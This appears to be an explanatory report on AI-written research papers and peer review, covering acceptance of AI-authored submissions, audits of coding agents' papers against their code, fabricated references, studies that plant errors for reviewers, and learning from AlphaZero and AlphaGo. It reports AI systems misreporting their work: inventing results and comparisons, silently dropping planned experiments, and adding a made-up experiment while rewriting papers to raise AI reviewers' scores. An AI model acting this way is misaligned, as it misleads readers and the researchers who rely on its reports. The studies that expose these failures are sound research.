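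Lu and colleagues report in *Nature* that the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If each of three papers had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22 percent of the time, so one acceptance out of three is somewhat below average but not surprising. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Common problems with the system's papers include underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations.

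The article also reports that the system's papers get better as the underlying language models improve, as judged by another AI system, the Automated Reviewer. On papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66 percent, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the human reviewers had wrongly accepted 17 percent and wrongly rejected 52 percent. The rising scores it gave may reflect real progress, but they are weak evidence that any particular paper is sound.

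### Zochi at a main conference

In 2025 the company Intology announced that its system Zochi had become the first AI to "independently pass peer review" at a top-ranked conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). This conference is much more selective than the ICLR workshop. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20 percent. Zochi's paper, on weaknesses in the safety training of language models, got a score of 4 from the meta-reviewer, who weighs the individual reviews. Intology says this put it in the top 8.2 percent.

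The word "independently" needs some qualification. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, people chose the general topic, and Zochi found a research question, developed and tested a method, and wrote the text. Staff made the figures and fixed formatting and minor writing errors. They also checked all the results and code in several rounds of internal review before submission, and wrote the replies to the reviewers.

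These last two contributions matter most here. The ACL reviewers saw work that people had already checked, and they could question authors who presumably understood it. The ICLR reviewers judged papers whose faults the developers had left in place. The ACL acceptance is therefore good evidence that an AI system can do most of the work on a successful paper, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the checks.

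Intology's staff are the paper's authors, and the company recommends crediting AI systems in the acknowledgements. This fits ACL's publication-ethics policy, which defines an author as a person. Intology submitted only this one paper to the conference, so its account gives no failure rate either.

### Later acceptances and conferences for AI authors

A later main-conference paper also involved a good deal of human work. The Agentic Scientist, a system built from coding agents, helped researchers extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual technique. The researchers thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it as a talk. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the system as a tool and the accepted paper as the work of its human authors.

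Other events have invited AI-written papers, and their acceptance rates give a better idea of how often such papers succeed. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that required an AI as first author. Three language models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organizers accepted 48, or 19 percent of the submissions.

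Authors reported that the AI had done at least 95 percent of the work at every stage for 23.3 percent of submissions, but only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of about 12 percent for these nearly autonomous papers and 21 percent for the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human guidance, though with so few acceptances the difference could be due to chance.

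The AI reviewers sometimes praised papers that a human expert distrusted. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished their experiments or reported only the favorable results.

The International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS) 2025 considered both AI-generated and human-written papers. Each paper received three AI reviews, and a human expert decided whether to accept it. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform that ran the reviewing, reports that the conference accepted 31.7 percent of 82 AI-generated papers and 50 percent of 32 human-written ones. It concludes that the process was an active quality filter, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the process rejected the right papers.

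EvoScientist did far better than the other systems. All six of its papers were accepted, and one won a best-paper award (*EvoScientist*, 2026). If the conference had picked its 26 accepted AI papers at random, all six would have got in about once in 1,500 tries. The reviewers evidently valued something in EvoScientist's papers that most competing papers lacked, but acceptance alone doesn't show whether it was sounder research or better presentation.

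AI-written papers can also fail before they reach a reviewer. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test that *IEEE Spectrum* journalist Benjamin Skuse ran with the cooperation of the journal *IEEE Access*. Skuse used free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to write an optics paper about research that never took place. One screening tool flagged 12 invented citations, and another couldn't verify 24 references. An optics researcher thought the paper looked professional but doubted some of its physics.

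For a second paper, Skuse used FARS, a system that actually runs computational experiments. This one had no invented citations, and the screening tools missed its odd charts. The journal's editor noticed meaningless labels in the charts and said the journal would reject the paper anyway because it relied too heavily on preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. But the editor knew about the test and may have looked more carefully than usual.

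### Reading the code as well as the paper

An accepted paper proves that AI-written work can pass peer review, but a few hand-picked successes don't show how often such papers are sound. To measure that, researchers have to examine a whole batch, including the failures, and compare each paper with its code and data.

For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5), each write 39 computer-science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that sees only the manuscript, scored all 117. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper and its files by hand.

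| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Change when reviewers also saw code and logs | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Papers that did not match their own results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

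Claude Code's papers looked as good as typical human submissions when judged on the manuscript alone. The tool that scored them gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to 100 that it rejected. Codex scored half a point lower than Claude Code, although its papers were much more likely to match what it had done. Once reviewers could see the code, Claude Code's lead shrank to about a tenth of a point. Manuscript scores correctly put Kimi Code last, but they didn't reflect a large difference in honesty between the other two.

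Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it never ran. Codex tended to run small pilot studies and describe them as such, which made its papers more reliable but less impressive. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

The drop in scores is harder to interpret than the mismatches the researchers found by hand. The reviewers with access to the code were different AI systems from the one that read only manuscripts, so they may simply have been stricter. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply the full audit to human-written papers, whose code doesn't always match the text either. They also counted real references with incorrect details as fake, so the share of papers with wholly invented sources is probably lower than the figure in the table. The models date from spring 2026, and developers have released better ones since.

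The audit also casts doubt on a more recent success. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1 percent of the papers its AI system wrote met the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's standard for acceptance. Zhang and colleagues classified the Stanford reviewer's reviews of human papers and found that it favored accepting 76 percent of those ICLR had accepted, but also 52 percent of those ICLR had rejected. ScientistTwo's pass rate may therefore mean that its papers are good, or only that they satisfy a lenient reviewer.

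### Correct numbers with the wrong explanation

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited the output of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on the best existing AI models. Its developers had released 188 projects. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 that they couldn't check, mostly because data or trained models were missing. Three of the researchers checked by hand whether the code in the other 96 matched the accompanying report, and the team examined attempts to reproduce the results.

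In 28 projects, the code contradicted the report. The most common problem, found in ten projects, was a method that differed substantially from its description. In seven, test information had leaked into training or tuning. Outright fabrication was rare. One project had results typed directly into the code, and none had an invented dataset.

Only 33 of the 96 projects reproduced their reported numbers. Missing files and broken software caused many of the failures, so a failure does not mean that the reported numbers were false. In one project, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page.

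Eight of the 33 projects whose numbers could be reproduced had code that contradicted the report. In one, the report credited a technique with reducing the error on a standard benchmark from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. A reader of such a report would learn a correct number and a wrong explanation for it. Someone who applied the credited technique to a new problem might get no benefit. Rerunning the code would not reveal the mistake, because it would produce the reported number.

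The sample comes from one system and leaves out almost half of its projects, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They also measure whether the report matches the code rather than whether the science is good, and a badly designed experiment can match its description perfectly.

### References that do not exist

Fabricated references are easier to count because checking them doesn't require running anything. At Agents4Science, an automated search flagged at least one reference as suspicious in about 56 percent of submissions, though some of the flagged references may have been real works that the search missed.

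Human reviewers have also accepted papers with nonexistent references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that nearly 300 papers published at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025 had at least one. Reviewers for the 2026 conference caught many such references, but in its final checks ACL (2026) found more than 100 accepted papers that still had them. Human experts confirmed each case, and the conference then rejected the papers.

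ACL applied the rule whether a person or a language model had written the reference. A fake reference shows that nobody checked that source properly, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong. It may also make a claim look better supported than it is to readers who never look up the source.

Developers have tried to reduce errors like these. *AutoResearch* (2026) reports that, by the developers' own count, a system with checks built into each stage had 5 problems, compared with 11 to 27 for other systems on the same evaluation.

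Some AI-produced research is correct and important, and the best evidence for it does not depend on how a paper reads. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis after independent programs had checked it, so elegant prose couldn't have hidden a gap in it. People still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the intended theorem, but that is much less work than following the proof. Bianchi and colleagues also mention AI systems that helped design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) and generated hypotheses that experiments later supported. Most of the machine-learning papers in these audits have no comparable check. Rerunning their code is the closest equivalent, but it can fall short, as Shen and colleagues' eight projects show.

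### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Reviewers can also overrate a research idea before anyone has tested it. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, they randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

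After testing, scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the AI's initial advantage disappeared. The study is small, but its design is unusually good for examining whether initial ratings select better ideas, because it compares ratings of the same ideas before and after a real test. Funding projects by their initial ratings would have favored the AI's ideas without producing better papers.

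An AI system may also quietly drop the parts of a plan that made it attractive. The original idea for the ICLR workshop paper included standard language benchmarks, machine translation and a comparison with rival methods, but the finished paper tested only short, artificial arithmetic problems. Among Zhang and colleagues' three agents, Kimi Code planned the most experiments (13.2 per paper) and most often failed to follow its plan. But the number of planned experiments alone doesn't explain the failures, because Codex planned 5.7 per paper and followed its plans no more faithfully than Claude Code, which planned 10.6.

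### Rules for AI-written submissions

Journals and conferences have responded with different rules. Agents4Science required an AI as first author, while *IEEE Access* allows AI-generated text if authors disclose it. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, adopted one of the strictest rules for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. People had to write these papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes.

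NeurIPS (2026) explains that AI-generated text "is often slick" but can differ considerably from what its authors meant. Authors who submit it without checking it carefully leave that work to reviewers. The organizers accept that some authors verify every line, but a reader can't tell those authors from the others. The rule therefore addresses the effort of checking more than the quality of any one paper.

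To enforce the rule, the organizers used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. They rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, without review. They asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123, such as a version history showing the paper before and after AI use. Pangram had flagged none of 159 papers from a related conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, which suggests that false alarms are rare. However, the organizers used only ten passages to test which uses of AI it detects. Pangram also doesn't measure the quality of an argument, so the rule probably excluded some sound papers and admitted some poor ones that people wrote.

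Asking authors about their own work is a more direct test. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that authors who had submitted to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* couldn't answer an editor's basic questions about their papers. The article says any real author should know, for example, what a symbol stands for and which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. Answering such questions is much easier than giving the talk that Tao wants authors to be able to give. Good answers wouldn't show that a paper is correct, but if the authors can't answer, the reviewers may be the first people who have tried to understand the paper.

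## Tests of whether reviewers can tell sound papers from well-presented ones

To find out whether unsound papers get through peer review rarely or routinely, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many of these errors the reviewers reported. Medical journals were doing this long before AI systems could write papers.

### Errors planted in medical papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report noticed two errors on average. A few commented on four or five, and many found none. Reviewers did no better when they didn't know who the authors were or when they had to sign their reports.

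Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29 to 33 percent. Three such reviewers would together report about 64 percent of a paper's major errors if every error were equally easy to spot. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

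The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others. Rejections were therefore somewhat related to real faults, but many reviewers recommended rejection without mentioning this one.

Training helped only a little. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers attended a course and others used a self-taught package. ASAPbio, an organization that promotes changes in scientific publishing, reports that both groups at first found more major errors than untrained reviewers did, but this advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. Like people who have just failed to explain how a zipper works, they may have become more critical without becoming much more discerning.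 Cochrane, which summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the *BMJ* papers had also been good enough to publish before the researchers weakened them. They presumably still looked competent, so these trials test whether reviewers can recognize a well-presented but unsound paper. But nobody gave reviewers a badly written version with the same errors, so the trials can't show how much the good presentation contributed to reviewers missing them. Reviewers may have missed errors because they were in a hurry or didn't know enough statistics. Some may also have stopped listing faults once they had enough to justify rejection, so the counts may understate what they noticed.

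### Two committees for the same papers

Researchers don't have a list of the errors in ordinary submissions, but they can still check whether reviewers agree about a paper. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analyze the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

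| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the remaining papers.

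If there is a right decision for every paper, one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so a disagreement rate of 23 percent means that committees were wrong about at least 11.5 percent of papers on average. But many of the disputed papers were borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the committees' notes to identify decisions that could have gone the other way. When they counted these near misses as agreement, disagreement fell to 16 percent.

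The error rate could also be much higher than 11.5 percent, because two committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept the papers with the most references, which would agree perfectly and still choose badly. The same would be true if every reviewer gave higher scores to polished writing. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in scores, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. The other half came from shared judgments, which reflect a paper's quality but also any polish that impressed every reviewer.

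Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to get fewer citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken any correlation, and citations measure a paper's influence better than its soundness.

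### Rewriting papers to please AI reviewers

Some conferences have started to use AI reviewers, so authors may now write for them as well as for human reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatically rewriting a paper, without any new research, could raise an AI reviewer's score. They call such rewriting *paper laundering*.

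Researchers picked 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random and had AI models score them from 1 to 10. A language model then received each paper with its AI review and rewrote the paper to earn a higher score, for about 25 cents. It could not run experiments, and no person checked the result. The researchers tried every combination of two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and four sets of instructions.

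Scores rose by 0.45 points on average across these 24 combinations, a statistically significant increase in nearly all of them. On the scale used, a 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it, so the rewrite would mainly matter for papers already close to the threshold. Scores tended to rise more when a GPT model did the reviewing, perhaps because models give higher scores to text that resembles their own.

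On average, the rewriting model added about 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed about 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. The rewriting model also had the reviewer's objections and may sometimes have answered a fair one by making the text clearer. The 0.45 points therefore measure what rewriting can achieve without new research, which includes more than changes in style.

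This agrees with the laboratory finding that irrelevant neuroscience and jargon can make an explanation more satisfying. The rewriting experiment is closer to optimization, because the model revised each paper in response to its judge's comments instead of inserting a sentence chosen beforehand by a researcher. It also used whole papers, which give a judge far more to check than a short explanation. But only AI models judged the rewritten papers. Human experts might not give them higher scores, since irrelevant neuroscience didn't make explanations more satisfying to experts.

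Baumann and colleagues worry that AI reviewers make the same mistakes. Human reviewers' errors partly cancel out when a conference combines several opinions, but a rewrite that sways one AI model may also sway the others. For the 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers. Some of this agreement may reflect real differences between papers that human reviewers judge less consistently.

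AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15, partly because human reviewers agree so little with each other. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, even a perfect prediction of the reviewers' shared opinion would correlate at only about 0.37 with one reviewer's score. Compared with that maximum, GPT-5.1 did fairly well (0.26) and Claude poorly (0.12), though 60 papers are too few to rank them.

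Baumann and colleagues also examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detector classified as fully AI-written. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 percent of the time. Papers usually had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy. Among papers with at least two of each, the gap shrank to 80 versus 75 percent. The conference also based its decisions partly on these reviews, so the comparison measures their influence on decisions as much as their accuracy.

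They conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews. A system that did would have to preserve the variety of human opinion and resist simple manipulation, and even that wouldn't justify full automation. They want conferences, before using an AI reviewer, to test it against rewritten papers as well as hidden instructions, show that it is accurate and raises few false alarms, and publish its prompts and model versions. They also ask for studies of how AI suggestions change what human reviewers write, and for better rewards for careful human reviewing.

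They don't object to AI help with tasks that a person can quickly verify, such as finding references that don't exist. They also report favorable evidence from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

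### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

AI reviewers have become much better at finding errors. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer-science papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by planting 713 errors that each undermined a central claim of a machine-learning paper. GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39 percent of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages and 19 percent when it could name three.

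Three studies report higher rates. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used psychology papers, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used astrophysics and machine learning papers.

| Study | Papers | Best system found | Weakest system found |
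|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, in eight fields | 71.6% | 12.3% |
| Litvak | 10, in psychology | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, in astrophysics | 70.6% | 1.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, in machine learning | 81.1% | 1.7% |

The best systems found more than twice the share of errors that *BMJ* reviewers did, but the comparison is unfair to the reviewers. The studies used different papers and errors, and language models wrote many of the errors in the newer studies, which may make those errors easier for other language models to detect.

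The weakest system in the last two rows was OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences. It evidently learned to write something like a review but not to check a paper, though its small size may be the main reason. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave Claude Code's papers higher scores than Codex's more honest ones, found 40.7 percent of the astrophysics errors, and it reads only the first 15 pages of a paper.

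An AI reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code for a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, it found 28.8 percent of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote programs to check the numbers and found 61 percent.

Different systems also miss different errors. Six models together found 83.3 percent of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' study, and all of Litvak's systems together found 93 out of 100. The seven errors they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without it, a reader can't tell whether they ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A reviewer has to know what the paper should include to notice such an omission, because the remaining text contains no mistake.

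A system that flagged every sentence would find every planted error, so these rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems the original papers, and a panel of AI judges, helped by automatic checks, found that for most systems, fewer than 10 percent of flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30 percent false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. When Nguyen and colleagues put one system online, users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283, most often because the comment described a problem that wasn't there.

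But AI reviewers find plenty to criticize even in sound papers. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, raised about seven flags per unaltered astrophysics paper, and few were clearly false. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments per highly regarded machine-learning paper and 22 per poorly regarded one. The poorly regarded paper received more comments in 83 percent of pairs, although nobody had asked the model to predict quality. This is a good result, but the researchers judged quality by citations, awards and reviewers' scores, all of which may partly reflect presentation.

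An AI reviewer can also notice a serious problem and still recommend the paper. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 18 percent of fabricated papers, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

### When unsound submissions multiply

A modest rate of mistaken acceptance can do a lot of damage if many submissions are unsound. Let p be the share of submissions that are unsound, a the chance that a reviewer passes a sound paper, and b the chance that the reviewer passes an unsound one. The unsound share of accepted papers is then

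pb / [pb + (1 − p)a].

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer accepts 50 percent of sound papers and 20 percent of unsound ones. Out of 900 sound and 100 unsound submissions, the reviewer accepts 450 sound papers and 20 unsound ones, so about 4 percent of accepted papers are unsound. If authors use AI to produce another 800 unsound papers that are just as polished, the reviewer accepts 180 unsound papers, or 29 percent of all accepted papers, while being as careful as before. The last column of the table assumes that better polish also raises the acceptance rate for unsound papers to 30 percent.

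| Unsound share of submissions | Unsound share of accepted papers, if 20% of unsound papers pass | If 30% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 30% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 38% |
| 80% | 62% | 71% |

In practice, reviewers would probably become less careful because they would have more papers to read. Nguyen and colleagues cite a model by Liu and Tan in which overloaded reviewers make more random decisions, which encourages people to submit weak papers and adds to the load.

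A second check by an AI reviewer could considerably reduce the share of accepted papers that are unsound. Suppose half of submissions are unsound, and the AI stops 70 percent of the unsound papers that the first reviewer passed, along with 10 percent of the sound ones. The unsound share of accepted papers then falls from 29 to 12 percent. But if the polish that impressed the first reviewer also sways the AI, and the AI therefore stops only 30 percent of those unsound papers, the share falls only to 24 percent.

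## Studies that measure what people learned from machine-made artifacts

Reviewers can accept a paper without learning anything from it. To find out whether people have understood something a machine produced, researchers have to test whether those people can now do things they couldn't before. Chess and Go suit such tests because programs play both games far better than any person and can grade every human move.

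### Finding ideas inside a chess program

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that might be new to people, then tried to teach some of those ideas to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position along the way, its network produces a long list of numbers, the vector z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another vector v, and use the product v · z to measure how strongly the concept is present. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) with one it rated lower (z⁻), and looked for a v with few nonzero entries that satisfied

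v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The concept is then at least as present throughout the preferred plan as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, it is at most as present.

Most vectors found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favored ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

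They then checked whether each concept was teachable, using as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. They trained the student on some examples and tested it on others, and it improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

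To check for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 percent of those left. Fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is unusual compared with recorded human games, but some grandmaster may still have thought of it.

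### Four grandmasters before and after

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, but the concepts were not named or explained in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the two tests and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

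| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives the last change as 6 points, which doesn't match its own counts.) Together, the grandmasters went from 25 to 47 percent correct. They had become better at predicting AlphaZero, which counts as learning if learnability means falling prediction error.

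In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough that White could give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards.

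The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed level on three. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because eight gains, two losses and three ties with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is some evidence of learning but much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

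The study also had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so the later set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players of this strength routinely look for unnatural moves. The researchers could have tested this possibility by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, much as they did with the AI student.

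A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the player missed the idea. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they didn't rate their own understanding, so the study can't show whether those who felt they had learned more actually had.

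### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Research on Go covers far more people and decisions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves, drawn from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

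They graded the moves with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A move's quality is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which the chance of winning after it falls short of the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If the chance is 52 percent after KataGo's move and 49 percent after the player's, the quality is 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate analysis by Choi and colleagues, in which quality rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then leveled off. Younger players improved more.

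To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not in their records. After AlphaGo, players made these novel moves earlier in the game. The quality of novel moves rose by about 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, and were now only 0.09 points worse.

Because AlphaGo's arrival coincided with other changes, an earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), compared South Korean players in mandatory military service, who had little access to Go programs, with other players. Those in military service showed no significant improvement, while the others improved. Military service itself didn't seem to explain the difference, since players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had not clearly fallen behind.

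From March 2016, players could study only the moves AlphaGo had made. From October 2017, free programs let them try their own moves, see the program's reply and watch the estimated chance of winning change. Compared with the players in military service, other players reduced their average loss per move by 0.08 percentage points in the first period and 0.28 in the second. Only the second figure is statistically significant.

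The researchers conclude that players learned from seeing the AI's reasoning rather than its moves alone. But the gap between 0.08 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, and players had also had longer to adapt. The free programs also offered instant feedback and unlimited practice, so it is unclear how much seeing the AI's reasoning helped. The gains were concentrated in the first 50 moves, with no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140.

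### Did players understand the moves or copy them?

Experts sometimes change their play because an authority tells them to. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from 1996, when the celebrated player Go Seigen criticized a certain eighth move. Professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable record. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched those of AI programs much more often since 2017, but either copying or understanding could explain this.

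Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had merely memorized AI moves:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line. These improved too.
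- They added 600,000 AI moves to the records from before AlphaGo, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorized whole games, but they are weaker evidence against memorizing local patterns. A sequence of moves may be new as a whole but contain a familiar corner pattern, which a player can reproduce without knowing why it works. To distinguish copying from understanding, researchers could take a position where the AI's well-known move is best, shift a distant stone so that the move becomes a mistake, and see whether players still choose it.

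Beheim's own analysis of 118,348 games suggests that AI disrupted players' choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because Beheim examined the first two moves and Shin and colleagues followed much longer sequences.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on each other. This dependence is now stronger in professional games than it was before 2016, and closer to the level in a strong AI program's games. But the increase began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it. The increase also doesn't show that professionals play these complicated positions well, and human errors still become more frequent as the number of fights on the board grows.

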